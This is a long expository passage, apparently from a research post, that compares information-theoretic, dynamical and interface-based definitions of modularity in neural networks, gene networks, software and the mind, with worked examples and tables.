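Transfer entropy, a popular measure of influence between processes, is zero in both cases. It is the information that one process's past gives about another's next state beyond what the other's own past gives. It is therefore zero whenever a part's own past predicts its next state as well as anything could, a condition called information closure. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) considered the example somewhat unfair because no observation could tell the two systems apart. They therefore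 let the cells make occasional copying errors, which an observer can use to work out which cell copies which. With one error in a hundred, transfer entropy is still only 0.06 bits, while the strength of the connection by their own measure is 0.92 bits. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) uses both kinds of measure, transfer entropy for information transfer and Ay and Polani's flow for causal effect.

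### Three ways to wire three bits

Now let A be a fair bit and B a copy of it. There are at least three interesting ways to produce C.

If C also copies A, like the earlier machines that copied a coin flip, we get a simpler version of the duck example. B and C share one bit, but both interventional measures are correctly zero.

If C copies B, all the measures give one bit.

Finally, let C be A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they agree. Since B always agrees with A, C is always 0 and so has no mutual information with anything. If we force B to 0, C equals A, and if we force B to 1, C is the opposite of A. C is a fair bit in both cases, so its distribution doesn't depend on the value we choose, and Ay and Polani's flow is zero. The team's measure is infinite, because C is never 1 in the ordinary run but is 1 half the time in the experiment.

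The team's measure gives problematic results even when B copies A imperfectly. It gives 0.74 bits if B is wrong one time in ten and 2.33 bits if B is wrong one time in a hundred, although B is a single bit and cannot transmit more than one. These problems all come from the Kullback–Leibler term. Ay and Polani's denominator is the better choice for measuring the number of bits received.

Still, zero does not seem right for the XOR case either. C equals B when we hold A at 0 and is the opposite of B when we hold A at 1. So if we hold A fixed and set B by an independent coin flip, B and C share one bit of information.

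Ay and Polani's definition has a version that holds other variables fixed, or "imposes" them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats the plain flow as a measure of the total effect and the flow with imposed variables as a measure of the direct effect. For example, suppose X sends one fair bit directly to Z and a second one through Y. The total flow from X to Z is two bits, and imposing Y reduces it to one.

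In the XOR case, however, the flow from B to C with A imposed is zero. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) restates the definition, which draws B's values from the distribution that B has once we have imposed A. Since B copies A, imposing A also fixes B, and a fixed variable carries no information. The one bit that Ay and Polani found in their own XOR example was the flow from A with B imposed. In any deterministic network, the flow from a unit is likewise zero when we impose the input, because the input determines every unit's value. Subtraction failed for the same reason. To find B's influence, we have to hold the input fixed and also break B's dependence on it.

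XOR is the standard example of joint, or synergistic, information, which two sources provide together but not separately. The secret key, the electricity meter and the radio emission were an earlier example. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (Yang, Pan and Zhang, 2025) gives a way to calculate it for a system and its environment. The method sets both to every possible state equally often, calculates how much information the pair provides about the system's next state, and subtracts the information each provides alone. For XOR this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, the pair provides 0.81 bits and each input alone provides 0.31, which leaves 0.19 bits of joint information.

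Joint information makes module boundaries hard to draw because it does not belong to either source. *Information Flows?* (2015) criticises transfer entropy for assigning such influence to a single source. Suppose a cell's next state is the XOR of its current state and its neighbour's, which are independent fair bits. Transfer entropy from the neighbour is then one bit, even though the neighbour's state alone gives no information about the cell's next state. Conversely, the separate flows into a group from each outside element can add up to zero even when the group depends on all of those elements.

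### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues began, as the 2022 team later did for modularity, by listing what a measure should satisfy. They drew causes as arrows between variables and proposed five postulates for the strength of an arrow or a set of arrows:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without those arrows must still be consistent with the observed probabilities.
- If X → Y is the only arrow, its strength is the mutual information between X and Y.
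- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information that X and Y still have when we know Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They did not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five, but Ay and Polani's flow conflicts with several of them. Suppose B copies A so badly that it is wrong almost half the time, and C is again A XOR B. Someone who knows A can then learn almost one bit about C from B, so the fourth postulate requires a strength of nearly one bit. The plain flow is zero. The flow with A imposed is nearly one bit, as required, but it shrinks to zero as the copying improves. It would also change if B caused A, even if all the probabilities stayed the same, which violates the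 third postulate.

Their own measure treats an arrow as a wire. One cuts the wire from B to C and feeds the loose end at C with random values, which occur as often as B's usual values but have no connection with them. The strength of the wire is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut:

strength(B→C) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂( P(c | a,b) / Σ P(b′) P(c | a,b′) )

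Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine that works less well in old people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the wire between wanting the vaccine and getting it means handing out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the wire is how much this changes who becomes infected.

In the XOR case, C is always 0 before the cut and 0 half the time afterwards, so the strength is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. Unlike the team's measure, strength also can't become infinite. After the cut, the loose end still receives the right value b with probability P(b), so a single wire's strength is at most the entropy of B.

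| Measure, in bits | C copies A | C copies B | C = A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The 2022 team's measure | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Ay and Polani's flow from B to C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same flow with A imposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A held fixed, B set by an independent coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Janzing and colleagues' strength of B → C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows agree in these cases but can differ in others, because strength gives weight only to combinations of A and B that occur.

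### From wires to boundaries

Strength looks like the best of these measures for a single connection. But a module's boundary usually has many connections, and adding up their strengths doesn't give the strength of the whole boundary. Suppose one unit sends its bit to three others, and a fourth takes a majority vote of the three. Cutting any one of the voters' wires changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero, but cutting all three destroys a whole bit. Cutting more wires can also do less damage. If A is 1 nine times out of ten in the XOR case, the wire from B has a strength of 0.47 bits, while the wires from A and B together have a strength of only 0.29 bits.

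Even cutting the whole boundary at once can count the same information more than once. If a unit sends the same bit to ten units in another group, the ten wires have a combined strength of ten bits, but Ay and Polani's flow from the sender to the ten receivers, taken together, is one bit. The 2022 team wanted modularity to depend on the flow of information and not on architecture. By that standard one bit is correct, since the other nine wires only repeat the message. Flow therefore handles repetition correctly, although strength is the measure that gives the right answer for XOR.

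*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) offers another candidate measure, which requires no interventions and satisfies the postulates of Janzing and colleagues. It also obeys a chain rule, so the information from several sources can be split into the contribution of the first, the contribution of the second given the first, and so on. Ay and Polani's flow does not in general split in this way. A chain rule would let researchers calculate the exchange across a module's boundary piece by piece.

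The team tentatively planned to turn a measure of information exchange into a measure of modularity by splitting the network into two groups in every possible way and calculating how much information the groups exchange each time. The split with the least exchange gives the modules. The modularity score is the average exchange over all splits, divided by this minimum.

Suppose a system has four bits, a, b, c and d, where b copies a and d copies c. They can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Separating a and b from c and d gives an exchange of zero bits. Separating any single bit from the rest gives one bit, and the other two divisions split both pairs and give two bits. The average is 8/7, or about 1.14, and the minimum is zero, so the score is infinite.

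Giving two fully separate modules an infinite score makes the top of the scale very unstable. A leak of 0.01 bits between the pairs gives a score of about 114, and a leak of 0.001 bits gives about 1,140, although nobody would call the second system ten times as modular. Inverting the fraction would help. Minimum over average is 0 for separate modules and 1 if every division is equally bad, which fits the team's condition that the measure should have clear extremes.

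The more serious problem is that choosing the split with the minimum exchange tends to produce tiny parts. Suppose a network has two natural halves, each with 50 units that are either on or off, and the halves exchange six bits. A single unit can receive at most one bit and send at most one, so cutting it off gives an exchange of at most two bits, and the procedure would never choose the halves. The team realised that small groups send little information and that the measure would need some weighting to correct for this, but they had not decided which.

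Integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, has the same problem. It measures how much information a system generates beyond what its parts generate. That amount depends on how the system is divided, so the theory uses the division that loses the least information, called the minimum information partition. Under the theory, a system is highly integrated only if even this division loses a lot of information, whereas someone looking for modules hopes to find a division that loses little. Without a correction, both searches would usually cut off a single element.

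An early version of the theory corrected for size by dividing the loss by the maximum entropy of the smaller part, which for on–off units is the number of units in it. In the example above, splitting the system into halves then scores 6/50 = 0.12, while splitting off a single unit that exchanges two bits scores 2, so the split into halves is chosen because its score is lower. The normalised cut divides by the size of each group for much the same reason.

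But the result can depend heavily on which correction is chosen. Suppose the same network also contains a group of ten units that exchanges 1.3 bits with the rest. Its score is 0.13, slightly higher than that of the halves, so the halves are still chosen. If its exchange drops to 1.1 bits, its score falls to 0.11 and the group is chosen instead. The early theory used the corrected score only to choose the partition and then reported the uncorrected amount, so a change of 0.2 bits in one corner of the network reduces the reported exchange across the "weakest" boundary from 6 bits to 1.1. Dividing by the square root of the group's size would have picked the group of ten in both cases, and information theory doesn't determine which divisor is correct.

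### Which inputs, and which interventions?

Every measure in this family depends on how often the different inputs occur. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* that mutual information can vanish either because two variables are unrelated or because one of them never changes. For example, a perfect wire carries no information if its source is always 1. So when the measured exchange between two groups falls, a researcher can't tell from the number alone whether the connection has weakened or the inputs have become more predictable.

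The 2022 team chose the training data as inputs because the network was built for that environment. One commenter wanted to treat the recorded activations as samples and estimate the actual distribution behind them. A team member replied that no such distribution exists independently of the choice of inputs. Somebody else suggested also running the network on random noise. If the results matched, the choice of inputs would hardly matter, and a mismatch would be informative too.

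Yang and colleagues preferred to give every state equal weight. They argued that observed frequencies depend on where a system started and how long it has been running. The property they wanted to measure belongs to the mechanism, so in their view it should not change with either. They tested this on rows of ten cells that update according to simple rules. For some rules, the mutual information between a cell's successive states varied a lot with the starting position, whereas their own measure has one value for each rule.

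The drawback of equal weights is that states that almost never occur count as much as common ones. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar alternative, the *channel capacity*, which is the most information a connection could carry under any distribution of its source. They describe it as potential influence, whereas mutual information measures factual influence. They prefer factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate, though neither measure seems wrong.

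The team said they were least sure about the intervention itself. If we draw B's values without regard to the input, we create combinations that never occur in practice, such as a picture full of ducks with an internal signal for "no ducks". Ay and Polani describe two systems in which X and Y both copy the same fair bit. In one system, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X if X and Y agree and otherwise tosses a coin. X and Y always agree, so the two systems behave identically, yet the flow from X to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second.

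Someone who only wants to know how the network does its present job can ignore what Z would do if X and Y disagreed, but the difference matters to someone who plans to replace X, because the new part may not always agree with Y. One reader of the team's proposal was uneasy that it would deliberately put a possibly advanced AI system into states outside its training, and suggested training a second network to predict some activations from others instead. But a duck counter's activations help to predict a shadow counter's, so this would bring back the confusion between sharing and exchanging information.

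### The cost of counting bits

The calculation is enormous even for a small network, since 100 units can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. The team suggested estimating the average from a random sample of divisions and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm. The exchange must still be measured for each division examined. With 60,000 training pictures, trying every recorded state of one group on every picture takes 3.6 billion runs.

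The difficulty remains even if we treat the training data as the whole population. If every picture produces a slightly different pattern of activity in each group, we can identify the picture from any one group's pattern, so the mutual information between any two groups is log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits wherever we draw the boundary. Flow has the same defect. If every combination of a picture and a forced state produces its own pattern in the receiving group, the flow is also 15.9 bits, even if the forced state changes that pattern only in the tenth decimal place.

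The team dealt with this by sorting each unit's activations into about ten buckets and ignoring differences within a bucket. The width of the buckets affects the result. For an exact copy of an evenly spread signal, ten buckets give 3.3 bits and a hundred give 6.6. Wide buckets also hide any influence too weak to move a signal from one bucket to the next. A group of ten units has ten billion possible combinations of buckets, which is more than the number of runs in the full experiment.

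Janzing and colleagues avoided buckets by estimating strength from the distances between data points. This worked fairly well on simulated linear systems with a few variables, though the estimates for some connections were noticeably biased. The errors became large as the researchers reduced the noise, because the true strength of a noiseless connection between continuous variables is infinite. An ordinary trained network has no noise when it runs, so the same problem can arise there if its inputs vary continuously. The strength stays finite on a finite set of pictures, but it can be as uninformative as the 15.9 bits above unless researchers add noise or round the signals. The team hoped to find a quantity that is easier to compute and rises and falls with the exchange, and to save the full calculation for occasional checks.

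## Is a module a part that runs on its own over time?

A measure of exchange gives one number for a boundary, but a small exchange that is negligible over ten steps can be decisive over a thousand. The economist Herbert Simon made time central to his account of complex systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that complex systems are often *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions between their parts are much weaker than interactions within them, but not zero.

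### Fast inside, slow between

Simon's example is a building with several rooms, each containing several cubicles. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, whatever is happening elsewhere. The rooms then slowly approach a common temperature. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Jianmei Yang, 2025) summarises Simon's two claims. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature of the next room and not on that of any particular cubicle.

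Simon and Albert Ando had proved a version of this in 1961, for systems in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values. They considered unconnected blocks with links of strength ε added between them. When ε is small, each block at first settles almost as it would without the links. After that, the proportions within each block stay nearly constant while the block totals drift, and one equation per block can describe the drift. These approximations can be made as close as one wants by making ε small enough.

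A small Markov chain shows both phases. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here the states are four cubicles, with 1 and 2 in one room and 3 and 4 in another. At each step, a walker changes rooms with probability 0.01 and, whether or not it does, is equally likely to end up in either cubicle of its room. A walker in cubicle 1 will therefore be in 1 or 2 after one step with probability 0.495 each, and in 3 or 4 with probability 0.005 each. The same numbers could describe heat, with the probability of the walker being in a cubicle as that cubicle's share of the total heat.

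If the walker starts in cubicle 1, then after one step it is as likely to be in 2 as in 1, so each room mixes in a single step. The imbalance between the rooms, the probability of being in the first minus the probability of being in the second, starts at 1. Each step multiplies it by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so it takes about 34 steps to halve (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). Mathematicians call this factor an eigenvalue. The chain's other eigenvalues are 1 for the total probability, which never changes, and 0 for the differences within each room.

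Simon used a parable about watchmakers to explain why nature should contain such systems. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, and each time the maker adds one, there is a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A maker who assembles the watch in one go needs about 2.3 million additions on average. A maker who builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into the watch needs about 1,200. The parable is a good reason to expect stable subunits in anything that evolved step by step, but it doesn't show that the subunits interact weakly once joined, which near-decomposability also requires.

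How modular the four cubicles are depends on how long we watch. *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) builds on *Markov stability*, a score from network science that makes this dependence explicit. The score is the probability that a walker is in the same group at time 0 and time t, minus what that probability would be if the two positions were independent. If the walker is equally likely to start in any cubicle, the partition into two rooms scores 0.98ᵗ/2, which is 0.49 after one step, 0.25 after 34 and 0.07 after 100. Treating every cubicle as its own group gives the highest score of any partition at time 0, but half the score of the two rooms from the first step onwards.

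In a system with more levels, the best partition can change with the time scale. We can put two of these buildings side by side and let the walker cross from one to the other with probability 0.0001 per step, while it still moves to the other room of its own building with probability 0.01. The four rooms score (0.9998ᵗ + 2 × 0.9799ᵗ)/4 and the two buildings score 0.9998ᵗ/2. The rooms are the better partition for the first 34 steps, and the buildings are from step 35. Both partitions are correct, so we have to choose a time scale before asking which modules the system has.

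### Following a disturbance

As *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* notes, Simon also suggested that modules can contain the effects of harmful disturbances. Kolchinsky and colleagues turned containment into a definition that applies to any system whose rules of change are known. They run the system from some starting state, then run it again after slightly altering one or more variables, and compare the two runs at time t. For each group S of variables, they calculate m_S(t), the size of the difference within S divided by the size of the difference in the whole system. They repeat this for many alterations, and give a partition the score

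Σ ( E[m_S(0) m_S(t)] − E[m_S(0)] E[m_S(t)] )

where the sum runs over the groups and E is the average over alterations. The first term is large if the groups that were disturbed at the start still contain most of the disturbance. The second is what one would expect if the place where a disturbance ends up had nothing to do with where it began. The modules are the groups in the partition with the highest score.

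For example, suppose four variables form two pairs, we disturb one variable at a time, and 90% of the disturbance is still in the same pair at time t. The score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Once the disturbance has spread evenly, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the variables are amounts of heat in cubicles, this is the same calculation as Markov stability, but it also works for systems that have nothing like a random walker.

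Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the definition on coupled logistic maps, in which each variable follows a simple rule that can produce chaos and other variables also influence it. One system had 80 variables in 8 groups of ten. The groups formed 4 pairs, and the pairs formed 2 halves. Coupling strength was 1 within groups, 0.01 within pairs and 0.0001 within halves. The variables were so chaotic that they showed no strong correlations over 10,000 steps, so searching for correlations would not have revealed the groups. The new score recovered all three levels, each over its own range of time scales. After about 50 steps, disturbances had crossed between the halves and the score was near zero.

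Another test used a ring of 100 variables, each coupled equally to its nearest neighbours. The researchers let the ring run for 10,000 steps from a random state and then disturbed one variable. When the coupling was weak, the disturbance reached several neighbours within about 50 steps and then stopped spreading, and the highest-scoring partition stayed stable over a wide range of times. When the coupling was stronger and the variables were more chaotic, disturbances spread around the whole ring in about 100 steps, and no stable modules appeared. In the weakly coupled ring, variables 1 to 40 were in modules by about step 2,000, but the rest took almost 7,000 steps. A measure based only on connections could not have located the boundaries of these modules, because the wiring is the same at every variable.

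The modules also depended on the disturbance. When the researchers disturbed several adjacent variables at once, small modules merged into larger ones. A partition therefore has a score only for a given starting state, time scale and type of disturbance. Kolchinsky and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the same brain region can join different assemblies at different times, and cells can respond very differently to losing two genes together than to losing either one alone. When no time scale is of special interest, they favour partitions that stay the same over a range of time scales. This is sensible, but the range still depends on which starting states and disturbances the researcher tries.

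Unlike mutual information, the score also depends on the scale used to measure each variable. Suppose a disturbance leaves a difference of 1 in a variable inside the group and the same difference in a variable outside it, so that the group contains 50% of the total. Measuring the outside variable in units ten times as large reduces its difference to 0.1 and raises the group's share to 91%, although the system hasn't changed. Rescaling lowered the n-cut of the four-unit chain in much the same way. The choice of scale was harmless in these experiments because all the variables were of the same kind, but units in a neural network often have no natural common scale.

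When differences are added up, as in these examples, the score is equivalent to a version of the Q score on a specially built graph. The weight of the edge from i to j is the average product of i's initial share of the disturbance and j's later share. Researchers can therefore use existing fast algorithms to find the best partition. But Kolchinsky and colleagues left open whether their score also has a resolution limit like Q's.

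### Levels that predict themselves

To predict which room the walker will be in next, we need to know only which room it is in now. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study descriptions of this kind, which they call closed. (This is a different idea from organisational closure in living systems.) Let X be the full state of a system, here the cubicle, and let Z be a coarser description calculated from it, here the room. Z is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

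I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

From either cubicle in the first room, the probability of being in that room at the next step is 0.99. Knowing the cubicle as well as the room therefore doesn't help predict whether the next step will be in that room, so the room is informationally closed.

The other two types of closure use ε-machines. An ε-machine groups together all past histories that give the same forecast of the future. Each group is a *causal state*, and the machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. Z has an ε-machine built from its own history. Rosas and colleagues also define a υ-machine for Z, which groups the histories of X by what they imply about Z's future. Z is *causally closed* if the two machines have equivalent states, so that Z already contains all the information in X that matters for Z's future. They compare this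 to software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b but not on the details of the transistors that store them.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, even though informational closure compares only amounts of information. They add that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X describes the system completely. Otherwise, it gives a best guess of those results from the available data.

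Z is *computationally closed* if merging states of X's ε-machine gives Z's ε-machine. If Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse. Suppose the walker in the original building leaves its room with probability 0.02 from cubicles 1 and 3, and never leaves from cubicles 2 and 4. As before, it is equally likely to end up in either cubicle of a room. Once the chain has settled, someone who sees only the rooms sees a change with probability 0.01 at each step. The ε-machine for the rooms has one state per room, and merging the four cubicles in pairs gives the same machine, so the room is computationally closed. But someone who sees the cubicles knows whether the probability of a change is 0.02 or 0. This gives them about 0.01 bits more information per step about the next room, so the room is not informationally closed.

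This altered building is still nearly decomposable, so weak links between blocks do not guarantee exact closure. They are not necessary for it either. If the walker changed rooms with probability 0.9 from every cubicle, its room would still be informationally closed, although the walker would not stay in either room for long.

Closure identifies a self-contained level of description, which need not correspond to any part of the system. Rosas and colleagues give the example of the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber is closed because the probability that it rises or falls depends only on that number, not on which molecules are there. But the number depends on every molecule in the gas, so it does not single out a group of molecules as a module.

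The same is true of their example of a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which neurons turn each other on and off. The closed description lists how similar the current activity is to each stored pattern, and every neuron contributes to every similarity.

They also consider a walker on a network of communities. A description that records only the walker's current community is closed, and so is one that records only that community's size. If there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the description by size groups the three larger communities together, even though their links to each other are no stronger than their links to the smaller ones. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats closure as what makes a level of nature well defined, but uses "modular structure" to mean the appearance at an intermediate scale of new entities that interact weakly with one another.

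We can apply closure to a part of a system by letting Z be the state of that part alone. Researchers first used informational closure in much this way, to measure how autonomous an organism is from its environment. If a part is closed, the rest of the system never helps to predict what it will do. Such a part usually takes no input, but few useful modules work without input. A heart beats faster in response to nerves and hormones, so the state of the whole body predicts its rate better than its own past does.

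Some parts are closed for reasons unrelated to being a module. Rosas and colleagues point out that a source of pure noise is closed because nothing predicts it. They address this case by looking at its ε-machine, which has only one state and so performs no real computation.

The two cells that start in opposite states and copy each other are each informationally closed, and by the equivalence theorem also causally closed, yet resetting one changes what the other does next. The definition does not capture this influence because it covers only histories that occur without intervention, and in those histories the two cells are never in the same state.

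### Three circuits from four genes

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, found modules in a fruit fly gene network that, like those in the ring of identical variables, did not show in its wiring. They studied the gap genes, which help to lay out the segments of the embryo. Four of these genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, are active in broad bands along the trunk and repress one another. The network is so small and densely connected that the researchers could not identify any structural clusters in it.

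They used a mathematical model they had already fitted to measured protein levels, with a separate copy of the four-gene network for each of 41 cell nuclei along the trunk. At the start of the last modelled stage, they removed one gene at a time and checked whether the other genes in each nucleus still behaved as before. In each of three regions, there was one gene whose removal made no significant difference.

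| Distance from the head end | Dispensable gene | Remaining circuit | Edges of the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | stay in place up to 52%, move forward beyond it |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | move forward |

All three circuits connect their three genes in the same pattern. Two of the genes strongly repress each other, which can work as a switch, and a weaker loop of repression through all three genes can produce oscillations. The strengths of the connections and the proteins supplied by the mother determine which behaviour appears. Simulated alone, each circuit reproduced the full model reasonably accurately in its own region. The main exception was the rear circuit, where the front edge of a band of *giant* activity failed to move. Verd and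 colleagues therefore claim to have found true modules only between 35% and 63%.

Any two of the circuits share two genes, and *Krüppel* is in all three, so no partition of the four genes can represent them. If we ignore the strength and direction of the connections, the circuits together link every pair of genes. The highest Q for such a graph is 0, reached when all four genes are in one group.

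Taking strength into account would pick out the two pairs of genes that repress each other most strongly, *Krüppel* with *giant* and *hunchback* with *knirps*. *The Drosophila Gap Gene Network Is Composed of Two Parallel Toggle Switches* (Papatsenko and Levine, 2011) proposes that the network consists of two relatively independent halves, each built around one of these pairs. Strong repression within pairs explains the basic arrangement of the bands. But Verd and colleagues attribute the movement of the edges to weaker repression between genes from different pairs, and dividing the network into pairs would cut these connections.

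The circuits also meet one expectation people have of modules, since a mutation could alter one and spare another. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, moving edges begin at about 40%, compared with 52% in the fruit fly. The researchers used their fruit-fly model to look for changes that could explain the difference, and one was stronger repression of *hunchback* by *Krüppel*, a connection that the front and middle circuits share. It made the middle circuit switch entirely to moving edges but left the type of behaviour in the front circuit unchanged, because only the middle circuit is close to a tipping point. Two modules that share a connection can thus be partly independent, because they can respond differently when it changes.

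The study is good evidence that a system can be usefully divided into modules without separate clusters in its wiring. It also counts against requiring that modules not overlap, as Q, the n-cut and Kolchinsky and colleagues' score all do. The fly is unlikely to be a rare exception. Verd and colleagues cite a computer search for gene networks that can perform two different functions. Some of the networks used a separate subcircuit for each function, some used exactly the same genes and connections for both, and most were in between.

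Even so, the fly study does not show that wiring is irrelevant. Each circuit is what remains of the network in a region where one gene has little effect. If we drew only the connections that have an effect in a given nucleus, we would get the three-gene circuit. This fits the 2022 team's view that a silent connection should not count. Each circuit is therefore the whole working network in its nucleus, so the study does not show several modules operating there at once.

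Verd and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where different circuits matter in different places. They suggest that one could also look for genes that are not needed at certain times, but this would miss modules that are active at the same time. An algorithm by Irons and Monk can find modules without relying on such differences in place or time. It searches for simple patterns of activity that combine to make up the long-run behaviour of a network whose genes are either on or off. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* reports that the algorithm helped to explain the switch-like behaviour of another set of genes involved in forming segments. Verd and colleagues did not use it for the gap genes because it is difficult to adapt to models in which protein levels vary continuously.

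## Is a module a part behind a small interface?

Nerves and hormones change a heart's rate, so the heart is not informationally closed. But they act on it through only a few signals, and the body mainly needs it to supply blood at a suitable pressure. An *interface* is the set of variables or messages through which a part and the rest of the system affect each other. If a module is a part with a small interface, it can depend heavily on its surroundings and be arbitrarily complicated inside.

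### Hiding design decisions

Around 1970, textbooks told programmers to divide their systems into modules with well-defined interfaces, but usually gave no advice on where to divide them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that makes a keyword index. The program reads lines of text and forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "small red house" also gives "red house small" and "house small red". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

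The conventional division follows the flowchart. One module reads the text into memory, and others list the shifts, alphabetise them and print them, while a master module runs the rest in order. They all work directly on shared tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a decision that might later change. A line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules can reach it only through functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. Similar functions give access to the shifts and their alphabetical order. Parnas went through five likely changes and worked out which modules a programmer would have to rewrite for each.

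| Change | Flowchart division | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | input | input |
| Stop keeping all the text in memory | every module | line storage |
| Stop packing characters four to a memory word | every module | line storage |
| Store the shifts themselves, not an index to them | circular shift, alphabetiser, output | circular shifter |
| Alphabetise gradually, not all at once | alphabetiser, output | alphabetiser |

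Parnas called his criterion *information hiding*. His comparison is an argument, not an experiment. A good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, so it has none of the problems that make people want modules. Parnas thought the second division was easier to understand, but he described this judgment as subjective. The method also relies on guessing correctly which decisions will change. But he had some evidence that the benefits extend further than planned. A division his group had made for one translator of a programming language turned out to suit both compilers and interpreters, although these run very differently.

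Line storage would score badly on a measure of information exchange, because almost every action of the program uses it. Parnas also pointed out that the two divisions could produce identical programs once assembled into machine code. The boundaries would then exist only in the source code, the documentation and the assignment of work to programmers. Biologists and researchers who examine trained networks have only the running system to study, so they can't apply his criterion directly.

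### Keeping outside information out

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) centres on a restriction in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of his modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The one he considered more or less essential is *informational encapsulation*, which means that a system processing its input cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the belief that they are equal does not seem to reach the system that produces the impression of length.

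Parnas's rule is closer to another feature on Fodor's list, limited access from outside. People who hear a sentence are aware of its meaning but not of the steps by which they worked out its sounds and grammar.

Encapsulation requires a firm distinction between a system's input and the information it looks up, because if everything it looked up counted as input, every system would be encapsulated. One of the main objections to encapsulation comes from speech perception. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". Speech perception therefore uses visual information, which seems to refute encapsulation. Defenders reply that a single speech system takes both sound and vision as input. That is plausible for speech, but it saves the theory by changing what counts as input. The same reply is harder to apply to another illusion, in which people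 who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes, because no plausible specialised system would combine flashes and beeps.

Expectations also seem to affect hearing. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. A store of English words inside the language system could not alone determine which word they hear, since it contains both.

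Adults in some non-Western societies are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, and children are often more susceptible to it than adults. This suggests that years of experience shape the visual system, but not that a belief can immediately change what somebody sees, so encapsulation could still hold in adults.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious challenge is evidence that beliefs and desires directly affect vision. For example, people report that desirable objects look closer. Sceptics answer that such reports may reflect judgement or attention. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up study in which participants were told to report only how far away the target looked.

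Fodor thought reasoning could not be encapsulated, because almost anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, therefore requires only that some outside information be unavailable to a module. But a system that could use everything except one fact would pass this test, so a useful definition has to specify how much information may cross the boundary.

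### The shortest sufficient message

One way to measure an interface is by the shortest message that would do its job. Suppose one part of a system holds x and another holds y. The part with y has to produce f(x,y) after receiving a single message from the part with x. We can write f as a table with a row for each value of x and a column for each value of y. If two values of x have identical rows, they can share a message, because the answer is the same whatever y is. If their rows differ, they need separate messages, because for some y the answers differ. The shortest message that always works therefore has

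log₂(number of distinct rows)

bits, rounded up to a whole number. Computer scientists call this one-way communication complexity.

For example, let x be a number from 0 to 7. If y is a single bit and f is "parity of x, XOR y", all even values of x have the same row and all odd values share another, so the message needs 1 bit. If y is a number from 1 to 7 and f is "x is at least y", the row for x has yes in the first x columns and no in the rest. All eight rows are different, so the message needs 3 bits, which is enough to send x itself.

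Multiplying a signal by ten doesn't change this count, and neither do differences in the tenth decimal place if they never affect the answer. The definition therefore avoids two problems with measures based on weights or mutual information. It also needs no probabilities, but a value of x that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as any other.

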